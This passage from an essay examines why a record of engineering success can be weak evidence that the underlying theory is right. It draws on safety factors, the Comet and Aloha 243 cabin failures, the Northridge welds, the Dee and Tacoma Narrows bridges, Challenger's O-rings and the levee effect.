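The masons' stone was always strong enough. A stone column would have to be about 6,500 feet high before it crushed the blocks at its base, and the spire of Salisbury Cathedral reaches 404 feet. The engineer Jacques Heyman later explained that when stone is this far from crushing, a building's stability depends on its shape and hardly at all on its size. So a rule of proportion that works for a chapel also works for a cathedral. The masons did not have this explanation, and their rule does not work for other kinds of structure. Hammack points out that a skyscraper designed with it would collapse under its own weight.

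Hammack also overstates how well the cathedrals lasted by saying that only a small fraction fell, and then only after centuries of weathering and neglect. At Beauvais, the choir vaults fell in 1284, about twelve years after the builders finished them. Historians have also had to reconstruct the rules partly by measuring churches that still stand, so the evidence mostly leaves out the methods used for churches that fell early.

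Modern engineers also use a good deal of knowledge that isn't theory. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti sorted engineering knowledge into six kinds. Besides theoretical tools, they are basic ideas about how a type of machine works, specifications, tables of measurements, practical know-how and ways of going about a design. One of his cases is the wind tunnel tests of model propellers that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford University for about ten years from 1916. No theory was accurate enough to tell designers which shape to choose, so Durand and Lesley varied the shape systematically and recorded how each version performed. When a propeller chosen from their results flew well, that was evidence for their measurements but not for any theory of why propellers work.

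### What a safety factor hides

Most bridges today depend on a theory, but engineers never rely on it alone. They calculate a strength and then leave a margin, the safety factor. If the formula for a girder overstates its strength by 30 per cent, a girder calculated to hold 130 tonnes breaks at 100, and the true safety factor is the intended one divided by 1.3.

| Intended factor | True factor | Under the expected load | Largest overstatement the bridge would survive |
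|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.92 | Stands | 150% |
| 1.5 | 1.15 | Stands | 50% |
| 1.25 | 0.96 | Fails | 25% |

If a formula overestimated the strength of bridges by 30 per cent, a country could still build thousands of them with a safety factor of 2.5, and the error would bring down none. Its engineers would have excellent evidence that the formula and the margin work together, but almost none that the formula is right. An engineer who trusted the formula and one who suspected the error would both expect every bridge to stand, so no number of standing bridges would give either of them a reason to change their mind.

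To settle the matter, they have to load the girder until it fails, which one expects to happen at 130 tonnes and the other at 100. A few such tests, allowing for variation in the steel, would be better evidence about the formula than all the bridges in the country.

Light traffic can also hide errors. If the heaviest load a bridge ever carries is 60 per cent of what its designers assumed, an intended safety factor of 2.5 becomes about 4.2 for actual traffic. The bridge would stand even if the formula overestimated its strength by a factor of four.

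Engineers are right to leave margins so that mistakes like these do no harm. But such a mistake stays in the handbook, and someone who uses the formula with a thinner margin can be hurt.

### From success to truth

Philosophers have argued for decades about a broader version of the fourth premise. In 1975 Hilary Putnam defended realism, roughly the view that our best scientific theories are at least approximately true, as "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". He thought that if nothing like electrons existed, it would be an astonishing coincidence that calculations about electrons keep coming out right. On this view, a theory's truth best explains its success, so we should believe the theory.

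Larry Laudan replied in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981) with a list of once-successful theories that were false, including the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric and the theory that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. In 1824 Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to work out the greatest efficiency that any steam engine could reach. Although heat is not a fluid, he correctly concluded that this limit depends only on the temperatures between which the engine works.

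Realists have two main answers. One is that success counts for much more when a theory correctly predicts something new than when it fits what people already knew. The other is that the parts of a false theory that produced its successes usually survive in its successor, as Carnot's limit did. Both answers are reasonable, but they support belief only in the parts of a theory that had to be right for it to succeed, and someone has to work out which parts those are.

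Success can also be explained without appealing to truth or miracles. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that scientists drop theories that fail, so the ones still in use are bound to be successful. This explanation fits the masons' rule fairly well, since builders had been refining it for about a thousand years and presumably rarely copied walls that fell.

Charles Parsons's steam turbine of the 1880s shows that an engineer may need only part of a theory. Steam released all at once rushes out at about 1,200 miles per hour and wrecks the machine. Parsons let it expand in small steps through thirty bladed wheels, so he had to know its volume at each step and its speed between the blades. According to Hammack, the volumes came from tables of measurements that Henri Victor Regnault had spent nearly thirty years compiling, with little interest in theory. The speeds came from a method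 by William Rankine, whose papers on heat often relied on a now-forgotten hypothesis about whirling molecules. The turbine's success shows that the tables and the method were about right for steam under those conditions, but it is not evidence for or against Rankine's hypothesis.

Putnam's argument therefore applies to the quantities an engineer used, over the range in which large errors in them would have made the product fail. Beyond that, Laudan's warning applies, and engineering success is weaker evidence than a successful laboratory prediction, because engineers add margins that help a product work even if the theory behind it is wrong. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) observes in a footnote that Newton's mechanics would have served engineers as well as Einstein's until at least the middle of the twentieth century.

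Newton's errors are too small to matter to a bridge, but other accepted beliefs have been wrong in ways that did matter.

### The Comet's cabin

The De Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as its rivals. The pressure difference between the inside and outside of its cabin was about 50 per cent greater than usual. British rules required a design that could bear twice the working pressure. De Havilland designed the cabin to bear two and a half times the working pressure, and tested sections of it to twice that pressure.

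The company believed that a cabin that came through such a test undamaged would not fail in service through fatigue, the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records that the regulator and other experts shared this belief. By 1953 engineers had begun to worry about fatigue in cabins, so De Havilland repeatedly pressurised the front section. The skin cracked at the corner of a window after 18,000 cycles. No Comet had then made more than about 800 pressurised flights, and the company expected each aircraft to make about 10,000.

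On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. De Havilland modified the aircraft to deal with every cause its engineers could think of. FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* notes that cabin fatigue was not among the suspects. Flights resumed on 23 March, and 16 days later a second Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. (Another had come apart in a violent storm near Calcutta in May 1953, but an Indian court blamed the weather, and the British inquiry saw no sufficient reason to disagree.)

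Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put the cabin of a Comet that had been in service into a water tank and simulated repeated flights. The cabin burst after 3,057 flights, including its real ones, which was less than a fifth of the number De Havilland's test section had survived.

Part of the explanation was that the stress at the edge of the window was much higher than the designers had thought. They had calculated an average of 28,000 pounds per square inch over two or three inches of skin near the corner. The investigators estimated a peak of about 45,700 at the very edge, roughly 70 per cent of what the metal could bear. The inquiry's expert assessors warned against comparing these figures directly, but they agreed that the peak was far higher than the company had suspected.

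If so, doubling the pressure should have taken the metal at the corner well past its breaking point, but the test section survived double pressure because aluminium alloy stretches before it breaks. The metal at the corners gave slightly and passed some of its load to the metal around it. When the pressure came off, those corners stayed a little stretched, so at normal pressure they then carried less stress than the corners of a new cabin would. The company had tested this same section to twice the working pressure before using it for the fatigue test. The strength test had in effect made the section more resistant to fatigue, and no passenger aircraft had been through that test.

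One of De Havilland's senior engineers had known that this could happen, but he judged that 18,000 cycles left a large enough margin to allow for it. The court thought his conclusion was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time, and it blamed nobody for the false belief. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* quotes a later British rule that required fatigue tests to use a complete cabin that had not already been through strength tests.

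The safety factor of 2.5 did provide a margin against bursting, but fatigue is a different failure. A margin covers errors in the quantity the engineers calculated, and it may not protect against a failure they believe they have already ruled out.

### Steel frames at Northridge

Many tall buildings in earthquake zones have a frame of steel beams and columns joined rigidly enough to resist sideways shaking without walls or diagonal braces. From the 1960s, builders usually welded these joints. Hamburger (2000) explains in *A Policy Guide to Steel Moment Frame Construction* that engineers expected such frames to be ductile, meaning they would bend in an earthquake without breaking.

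They had good reasons. Steel is very ductile, and laboratory tests in the 1960s and 1970s suggested that the usual joint would perform well. There were few reports of serious damage to steel buildings after Californian earthquakes in 1971, 1987 and 1989. Hamburger, Hooper and colleagues add in *Recommended Seismic Evaluation and Upgrade Criteria for Existing Welded Steel Moment-Frame Buildings* that the building code prescribed this joint in earthquake zones from 1985.

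The Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994, and inspectors found that welded joints had cracked without bending first. Some cracks ran all the way through a column. None of the welded frames collapsed, and many of the damaged buildings looked normal from outside. Los Angeles required owners to inspect nearly 200 buildings. About a third had real earthquake damage, though early reports had said that nearly every inspected building was damaged. More than 90 per cent of the damage was in about 30 buildings. An earthquake in Kobe, Japan, exactly a year later caused similar cracks.

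Few welded frames had been through severe shaking, so their good record in earlier earthquakes was based on much less evidence than it seemed. The record also missed some damage. Engineers later found cracked joints in the San Francisco area that most probably dated from the 1989 earthquake. The buildings with those joints had counted as successes for five years because they were still standing.

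The joints had also been changing. To save labour, designers used fewer and larger beams, which put more load on each joint. Builders adopted a faster kind of welding that sometimes left welds more likely to crack. Steelmakers produced stronger steel, and designers who didn't know this kept specifying the same joints, which were often too weak to match it. So engineers were applying a belief about 1960s joints to joints that were worse.

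Hamburger also reports that some early laboratory research had shown signs of the weakness. The general belief was reasonable, but its supporters had treated the tests as stronger evidence than they were.

### Aloha 243

On 28 April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands when an 18-foot section of the upper cabin tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, to her death. The pilots landed on Maui with some passengers sitting in the open air, and eight people were seriously injured.

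Boeing had designed the skin to prevent this. Strips called tear straps divided it into panels ten inches square. Engineers expected a crack to turn when it reached a strap, so that a flap of skin would open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches, which engineers thought was the longest that a broken engine blade could cause.

Boeing had tested this belief thoroughly. Its engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as they had predicted. They also pressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they planned for the aircraft, and found no major cracks.

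On the Aloha aircraft, the skin panels overlapped at joints held by glue and rivets, and the glue had not bonded properly. Salt water got in and corroded the metal, and the rivets took over loads that Boeing had meant the glue to carry. Tiny cracks grew at one rivet after another along the row, then joined so suddenly that the straps could not stop the tear. Boeing had tested a new, dry, well-glued fuselage, but the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had flown in salt air and had made 89,680 flights, against a design goal of about 75,000.

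Downer calls this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a technical assumption that proves false even though engineers had good reason to hold it. He argues that such accidents are unavoidable because a test always differs from real use in countless ways, and testers can control only the differences they think matter. They decide which differences matter by relying on the same theory they are trying to test. Boeing's engineers thought that fatigue depended on the number of times a cabin was pressurised, so they reproduced that number and left out the age and the salt.

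Until someone discovers the false belief, the same accident is likely to happen again, as it did to the Comet within three months. Downer contrasts such accidents with freak combinations of small faults, such as the one at Three Mile Island, which will probably never recur in the same form. Epistemic accidents should also be more common in novel designs, and each one teaches engineers something.

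Downer says that epistemic accidents must exist even if Aloha turns out to be a bad example, because some accidents result from false beliefs and even the most rigorous beliefs are uncertain. This doesn't quite follow, since every belief that ever caused an accident could in principle have been a careless one. That is very hard to believe given how many beliefs engineers act on, but the main support for the idea comes from cases, and the Comet is a good one.

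### Bad luck or bad maintenance

One objection is that "epistemic accident" is a flattering name for neglect. Downer foresees that people might use the term to escape blame, and admits that he has no simple rule for telling which accidents qualify. The objection can be tested on his main example, Aloha 243, which the official investigators saw very differently.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage. In a letter to the airline's president, NTSB (1989) listed what the company already knew. Its 737s were accumulating flights faster than any other operator's, in a corrosive climate. It had found a 7.5-inch crack on another of its 737s, along the same joint that later failed. Boeing had warned about these joints in 1972, revised the warning in 1974 and raised it to an alert in 1987.

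Aloha's inspectors had checked a different joint on the accident aircraft five months earlier and repaired it in two places. After the accident, investigators found cracks in that joint that must have been at least 0.09 inches long at the time of the check. The airline's electrical test reliably found cracks longer than 0.08 inches, so either nobody had done the test or somebody had done it badly. The inspectors' formal training in such methods had been one two-hour session. FAA's *Boeing 737-200* reports that almost every aircraft in the fleet had visible bulging, popped rivets or flaking paint along its joints, and that the airline had to scrap two other aircraft. A passenger had noticed a crack as she boarded but told no crew member before takeoff.

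So Downer is wrong to say that the accident was neither preventable nor foreseeable. Competent maintenance would probably have prevented it, and Downer's description of warning signs that even experts could not recognise does not fit a fleet in that condition. Aloha protested that it had met every FAA requirement. That may be true, but it would show that the requirements were inadequate more than it would excuse the airline.

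Downer is right, though, that Aloha's negligence doesn't explain why the roof came off. Boeing, the FAA and the airline all believed that a crack in the skin would lead to a harmless flap, and this belief affected the rules. When regulators drew up extra inspections for ageing 737s in the 1980s, they left out the thin cabin skin because they assumed that any damage there would be obvious. In 1987 the FAA made inspections compulsory for only one pair of joints, although Boeing had recommended checking the others too, including the one that failed.

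This belief became less reasonable over time. Decent tests supported it when Boeing built the aircraft in 1969. In 1974 airlines began to report that the tear straps were coming unglued. In 1981 another 737 broke up over Taiwan because of corrosion in its lower fuselage. By 1987 inspectors had found fatigue cracks in several of the joints. According to the FAA's account, many people knew this history but didn't fully understand its implications. By then, that was a failing, at least for the people whose job was to understand them.

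It is therefore more useful to judge a particular belief, held by particular people at a particular time, than the accident as a whole. Downer comes close to this in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* (2019). He suggests that the Fukushima nuclear accident was partly epistemic, because the plant's flood defences reflected the best knowledge of earthquakes when it was designed. But he concedes that the claim is weaker if operators have a duty to update their plants as the science changes. Operators surely have that duty. By the same standard, the Comet's designers are easier to excuse than those responsible for ageing 737s in 1988.

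### "Most of our stuff works"

Edward Constant's remark that most engineering works most of the time is also a reply to these doubts. Engineers reuse knowledge in each new design, so every product tests it again, and the knowledge that survives is reliable enough to act on even if nobody can prove it.

The history of aviation supports his view. After the Comet crashes, manufacturers changed how they tested cabins, and a redesigned Comet was carrying passengers across the Atlantic by October 1958. After Aloha 243, regulators ordered corrosion programmes and, eventually, fatigue tests to rule out the kind of cracking that had linked up along the joint. Another 737 tore open along a similar joint over Arizona in 2011, but the hole was about five feet long and the aircraft landed safely.

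Constant's reply is strong against anyone who infers from the Comet that engineers don't know what they are doing, but it helps less with the fourth premise. Repeated use tests a belief only in the conditions where people use it, and engineers can correct only the mistakes that are found. Downer remarks that if Aloha 243 had vanished into the ocean, other aircraft would surely have failed in the same way before anyone knew why. The cracked steel frames in San Francisco kept holding up offices for five years after the 1989 earthquake. They worked in Constant's sense, so nobody had much reason to look at the joints.

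## How success can weaken the safety behind it

The fifth premise of the everyday argument is that whatever produced the good record is still in place. Good records come from things that take money or effort, such as inspections, wide safety margins and staff who ask awkward questions. After years without a failure, people are tempted to cut back on these, and the record usually stays clean for some time afterwards.

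Suppose the council with 2,000 bridges starts inspecting them less often, and this raises the risk of collapse fivefold, from 1 in 100,000 per bridge each year to 1 in 20,000. The expected number of collapses over the next ten years rises from 0.2 to 1. But there is a 37 per cent chance (e^(−1)) that no bridge will fall in that time, and the council could then take its clean record as proof that it used to inspect too often.

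### The Dee Bridge

In the 1840s British railway companies needed many level bridges quickly, and their engineers often used cast iron. It resists squeezing well but breaks easily when stretched, and the underside of a loaded beam stretches. Foundries also rarely cast beams longer than about 35 feet. To cross wider gaps, engineers bolted castings end to end and ran wrought-iron bars, tightened with screws, along the sides to take the stretching. Pole, in *Life of Robert Stephenson*, dates the first of these trussed girders, with a span of 60 feet, to about 1839. The engineering historian Henry Petroski (2007), in *Why Things Break*, traces similar bridges to about 1830. He writes that engineers gradually lengthened them and accepted smaller safety factors because the bridges had served well.

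Robert Stephenson, a leading engineer of the day, first planned to carry the Chester and Holyhead Railway over the River Dee on five brick arches. He was worried about the foundations, so he switched to three 98-foot spans of trussed girders. These were nearly ten feet longer than any earlier spans of the type, according to *Design Complacency* (Velez, 2013), a student case study. For the same load per foot, the bending at the middle of a beam grows with the square of its length, so a 98-foot girder has to resist about 2.7 times as much bending as a 60-foot one.

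The cast iron alone had a safety factor of only about 1.5. *Dee Railway Bridge*, on Grace's Guide, reprints the inquest testimony of an engineer who said the established rule was to load a girder to no more than a third or a quarter of its breaking weight, a factor of 3 or 4. He thought larger girders needed more. Stephenson relied on the wrought-iron bars to make up the difference, but he couldn't calculate how much strength they added, and they may have made matters worse. They were anchored about four feet above the top of the girder, so when a train pulled them tight, they added to the compression that the train's weight already put on the top of the cast iron.

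The government inspector who passed the bridge in October 1846 disliked this kind of trussing. Petroski, writing in American Scientist (2004), quotes the engineer James Sutherland, who says the inspector virtually admitted approving the bridge "because of the number of apparently successful ones already built". The earlier bridges he relied on were shorter than this one.

There were other warnings. One girder cracked before the bridge opened, and Stephenson blamed a casting fault and replaced it. Painters working on the bridge saw the girders sag by several inches under passing trains, and one of them measured it with a ruler, but apparently nobody told Stephenson. On 24 May 1847, he had about 18 tons of broken stone laid on the timber deck because he worried that cinders from engines would set fire to it. The next train broke the girder beneath it, and five people died.

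Stephenson told the inquest that he had examined the bridge a few hours before the accident and found it sound. He felt justified in thinking so because trains had been crossing without interruption since October. Six had crossed safely earlier that day. If that was typical, about 1,300 had crossed in all, and by the rule of three, even that many safe crossings can't rule out a failure rate as high as one in 430. The rule also assumes that each crossing leaves the bridge as strong as before, but the government's investigators concluded that repeated heavy loads weaken cast iron.

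He blamed a derailment for breaking the girder, and two other prominent engineers supported him. The jury decided instead that the girder was too weak for fast trains. It also noted that railway companies were using or building more than a hundred similar bridges, and considered all of them unsafe.

Engineers have revised their explanation of the collapse. For some decades most thought that the weight of the deck, resting on one side of each girder, twisted the girder until it buckled. Peter Lewis of the Open University has more recently argued that cracks grew from the sharp corners of a decorative moulding. On either account, the bridge had little safety margin to absorb the mistake. *Success Syndrome*, an article on the collapse, attributes the bridge's lower safety factor and reduced stiffness to its predecessors' good performance. That is a reasonable inference about motives, but it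 is uncertain because Stephenson also had to deal with a doubtful riverbed and had a railway to open.

### Trusted designs taken too far

In 1977 Paul Sibly, a doctoral student at the University of London, and his supervisor, Alastair Walker, published a study of structural accidents. According to the forensic engineer Sean Brady, they examined 143 accidents and found a pattern among large bridges. The failures came about 30 years apart: the Dee Bridge in 1847, the Tay in 1879, the Quebec in 1907, the Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and several steel box-girder bridges in about 1970.

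Sibly and Walker argued that the engineers of bridges that collapsed had provided as much strength as the accepted method required. But the method ignored an effect that had been too small to matter in earlier bridges. As bridges grew longer or slimmer, the effect grew until it made one collapse. By then engineers had forgotten what the method was based on and where it stopped being valid.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State is the clearest example. Nineteenth-century engineers knew that wind could wreck a suspension bridge because it had wrecked several. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and protected his own bridges with stiffening trusses, heavy decks and diagonal stay cables. Other designers treated the Brooklyn Bridge as a success to copy, but over the next half-century they dropped these protections one after another (NASA, 2013), and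 each omission looked harmless because their bridges stood.

Leon Moisseiff, who designed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, wanted a light and slender deck. The main span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio for the George Washington Bridge in New York. Each foot of deck weighed less than a fifth as much as a foot of the George Washington's. Other recent suspension bridges had already begun to move in the wind. In November 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of 42 miles per hour destroyed it. The investigators concluded that Moisseiff had followed the accepted practice of the day.

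The other cases fit the pattern to varying degrees.

| Collapse | What engineers had come to trust | How far the bridge went beyond experience |
|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Trussed cast-iron girders | Nearly 10 feet longer than any earlier span of its type |
| Tay, 1879 | Iron trusses on tall piers | No single span was unusually long |
| Quebec, 1907 | Cantilever bridges | Main span almost 100 feet longer than the Forth Bridge's |
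| Tacoma Narrows, 1940 | Suspension bridges with light decks | Far narrower and lighter for its length |
| Milford Haven and West Gate, 1970 | Steel box girders | A type that had developed rapidly during the 1960s |

The Tay Bridge is the weakest case because its failure seems more like the result of poor work than of a good method taken too far. Its designer assumed barely a fifth of the wind force that the bridge might have met, and the chairman of the inquiry called it badly designed, badly built and badly maintained. The box girders are also a doubtful case. Firth, in *Learning from history*, describes them as a relatively new technology at the time, so engineers had hardly had time to forget the basis of the method.

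Sibly and Walker also started from collapses. *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs*, a 2012 online chapter, lists the conditions that Sibly found before them: longer spans, slimmer structures, more confidence in calculation and lower safety factors. Many bridges still standing were designed under the same conditions. The George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, has a main span nearly twice as long as any before it. The five collapses are good evidence of how a trusted method can fail, but estimating how often it will fail would require also counting the designs that stretched the method and survived.

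### A collapse every thirty years?

The intervals between the five dates are similar, at 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years. Sibly and Walker wondered whether 30 years was long enough for a communication gap to open between one generation of engineers and the next. They offered the timing only as a point for discussion and accepted that it might be a coincidence.

Five collapses give only four intervals, and whether they look regular depends on which collapses one includes. Sibly and Walker had 143 accidents to choose from, and the Tay Bridge shows that deciding whether a case belongs in the series takes some judgment. Most bridge failures also have little to do with the supposed cycle. In an American database discussed in Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail*, failures peaked in 1993, when the Mississippi and Missouri flooded.

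Petroski extended the series in a 1993 column. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters*, he forecast that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck is held up by straight cables running from towers, would fail catastrophically somewhere in the world in or around 2000. No completed bridge of this kind collapsed around then.

In 2004 he suggested that two footbridges had fulfilled the prediction instead. The Passerelle Solferino in Paris swayed on its opening day in 1999, and London's Millennium Bridge did the same in 2000. As each bridge began to move sideways, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it sway more. The swaying is a good example of the process Sibly and Walker described, because the sideways force of footsteps had hardly mattered in earlier footbridges. But neither bridge fell, and the forecast was about cable-stayed road bridges.

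A road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in August 2007. Petroski hadn't studied the collapse in detail, but he told Discover that the date "might still be in the range" (*The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of*, 2007). According to Brady, he later excluded it because it was caused by undersized connecting plates and involved no new type of behaviour.

A prediction of bridge failure is easy to satisfy if any type of bridge counts, at any time from 1999 to 2007, whether or not it falls down. Even if major failures of this kind happened at random, once every 30 years on average, there would be a 26 per cent chance of one in any nine-year period. Counting bridges that only wobble raises the chance. The next failure is predicted for about 2030, and the type Petroski thinks most likely to fail is still the cable-stayed bridge. That prediction won't be much of a test either unless somebody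 decides beforehand what will count as a failure.

### Challenger's O-rings

An organisation can use up its safety margin without changing a design. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how this happened with the American space shuttle. Each shuttle had two booster rockets built in sections, with rubber seals called O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. The designers did not expect the gas to damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

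Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, investigated the damage and judged the risk acceptable. Later flights also had damage but ended safely, so the engineers accepted more of it. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from what they originally expected as normal because nothing bad has followed. She stresses that the engineers mostly obeyed the rules. They reviewed each problem through the official procedures, and each time the next flight was approved.

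On 28 January 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. It was the 25th shuttle flight and by far the coldest launch. The cold had stiffened the O-rings that sealed the joints in the booster rockets, and one of the joints leaked.

Not everyone had come to see the risk as normal. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in writing six months before the launch that the joints could cause a catastrophe, and on the night before the launch he and several colleagues argued for a delay. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. This suggests that pressure from above mattered as much as habit. But Vaughan's account helps explain why the engineers lost the argument. Their company had vouched for the joints before every earlier flight, and they were now asking NASA to apply a stricter standard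 with little data to support it.

They also left out some of their best data, the flights without O-ring damage, which they treated as uninformative. Their discussion of temperature focused on flights with damaged rings, and damage had occurred in both cool and warm weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the undamaged flights and found good evidence that cold was dangerous: all four of the coldest launches had damaged rings, compared with only three of the other 20.

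The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The 24 safe flights before Challenger were weak evidence about the shuttle's risk. If the risk were 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 79 per cent. At the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, such a run would be almost certain, but that is only about 1.3 times as likely. The record of other rockets was much better evidence. Feynman reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25, and thought that special care might bring the rate for mature rockets below 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times,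 and two were lost.

Feynman also objected to officials' claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three. They based it on a ring that gas had eroded to a third of the depth at which rings failed in tests. Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not mean the beam to crack at all. The erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint, yet officials had counted it as evidence of a safety margin.

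The shuttle was closer to an experimental vehicle than to an airliner, so its history may be more extreme than what happens in established fields. Still, NASA repeated the mistake even after Challenger. Insulating foam came off the fuel tank on more than 80 per cent of the shuttle flights with usable pictures, and staff came to see this as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam punctured Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth.

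### Lucky escapes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge near-misses. They asked students, NASA staff and space-industry contractors to assess the manager of a fictional unmanned space mission who, under time pressure, had skipped a review and left a possible design problem uninvestigated. All participants read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings. In one, the mission went smoothly. In another, the design problem appeared but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be at a fortunate angle to the Sun. In the third, the problem appeared and the spacecraft was lost.

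Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and lower after the loss. The similar ratings were a mistake, because the lucky escape exposed a fault that the smooth mission did not and, if anything, should have lowered the manager's rating.

In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. The experimenters told everyone the odds of damage, but participants who also heard that earlier drives had ended safely were more willing to go. The danger felt smaller to them, although they had not worked out new odds. A safe outcome is a good reason to feel somewhat safer when the odds are unknown, but these participants already had them.

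These were imaginary missions, and nobody's life or career depended on the answers. People who run real launches have more time and information, but those at NASA still made the same error. Similarly, Petroski suggested to Discover that if the Titanic had missed the iceberg, people would have called it a great design, built bigger liners and perhaps left out the lifeboats.

### The missing bolts

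In January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The seats beside it were empty and nobody died. Bolts appeared to have been left out. Before the investigation was complete, Downer argued in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that such an elementary mistake was alarming because mechanical failures in airliners usually have obscure causes that tests could not have revealed.

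To Downer, the mistake suggested that Boeing had become less willing to make the expensive, hard-to-justify choices behind its safety record. The effects of such a change would build up slowly, so the record could look excellent for years after the company's habits had worsened. He also cautioned against drawing large conclusions from small samples.

The National Transportation Safety Board confirmed in 2025 that the bolts were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that others could repair some rivets, and nobody had recorded its removal. The board blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and criticised the FAA's supervision. The panel had crept upwards over about 150 flights before it came off, and passengers and crew would have counted each of those flights as a success.

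This is strong evidence that Boeing's production controls were poor in 2023, but weaker evidence that they had got worse, because the company also made elementary mistakes in its supposedly better days. In 1978 Boeing technicians repaired a Japan Airlines 747 incorrectly, using one row of rivets where there should have been two. The repair held for seven years, then failed in 1985, and 520 people died.

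The accident statistics don't show a decline either. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reis, in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), calculated that passengers worldwide had a 1 in 13.7 million chance of being killed per boarding from 2018 to 2022, compared with 1 in 7.9 million over the previous decade. The later period includes both 737 MAX crashes. But most aircraft flying in those years were built long before, so the figures are weak evidence of how well manufacturers have been building aircraft recently. And if Boeing has declined, its long success may not be the reason. Financial pressure and the loss of experienced workers could have caused the same decline at a company with a worse record.

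### Living behind a levee

People can also take on more risk when nothing goes wrong. Imagine a river that floods 100 houses about once every ten years, an average of ten houses a year. The town builds a levee, an embankment that holds back all but the worst flood in a century, and the average falls to one house a year. But the land now looks safe, and developers build on it until there are 1,500 houses. The average rises to 15 a year, more than before the levee, and the losses come all at once, to people who have probably never seen a flood there.

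Geographers call this the levee effect. It occurs only when people feel safer than they are and either more of them move in or fewer of them prepare.

American flood insurance rules may encourage people to feel safe behind levees. The federal programme maps the area that would be under water in a "100-year flood", one with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, and buyers with federally backed mortgages must insure houses there. If a certified levee can withstand such a flood, the land behind it officially leaves the floodplain and the requirement ends. Over a 30-year mortgage, however, the chance of at least one larger flood is 26 per cent (1 − 0.99^30).

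Ludy and Kondolf (2012), in *Flood risk perception in lands "protected" by 100-year levees*, surveyed a new housing estate of this kind in Stockton, California, where the ground ranges from about sea level to 1.6 metres below it. They wrote to 500 households and received 114 usable replies (23 per cent). About three-quarters of respondents had a university degree.

Of these residents, 59 per cent thought their risk of flooding was low and 6 per cent thought they had none. Most considered a flood about as likely as a house fire, which has about a 4 per cent chance over 30 years. Only three people correctly explained what a 100-year flood is. A common answer was that a major flood comes once a century. Just 12 per cent had discussed flooding with their estate agent. Two residents had asked whether the house was in a floodplain and been told that it wasn't, which was officially correct.

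Their sense of safety probably came from the official map. It can't have come from decades without a flood, because developers built the estate between 2000 and 2004. One resident wrote that the federal agency "set new standards and this should be safe". A layperson might sensibly reason the same way about a bridge. But the standard was a threshold for compulsory insurance, and residents read it as a judgment that the land was safe.

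Ludy and Kondolf conclude that residents believed the levee protected them from all flooding, but their figures are more mixed. Only 39 per cent were confident or very confident in the levee, 35 per cent rated their risk as medium or high, and 20 per cent had bought flood insurance, compared with about 1 per cent of households outside official floodplains nationally. The survey covered a single estate and had no comparison group. People also underestimate floods in places without levees, so the survey can't show how much of the misunderstanding the levee caused.

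A larger survey in Launceston, Tasmania, in 2021 tested whether such beliefs affect what people do. About 3,000 homes and businesses there stand behind levees that a 1-in-200-year flood would overtop. Of the 540 people who replied, only 15 per cent correctly identified the level of protection, while 63 per cent overestimated it. Just 41 per cent knew that they had flood insurance, and 11 per cent had a written emergency plan.

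The survey did not clearly show the pattern expected from the levee effect, in which people who overestimate the levees are the least prepared. People who knew that their building could flood were not significantly more likely to have insurance or a plan than people who thought it couldn't, although the result for plans was close to significance. Perhaps people who understand the danger can't afford insurance, or don't know what a plan should contain. Because everyone surveyed lived or worked behind the levees, the survey can't show whether they would have prepared better without them.

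Feeling safe behind a levee is sometimes justified. Dutch residents tend to know little about how well their dikes protect them, but the protection is extremely high, so their low level of worry may match the risk fairly well.

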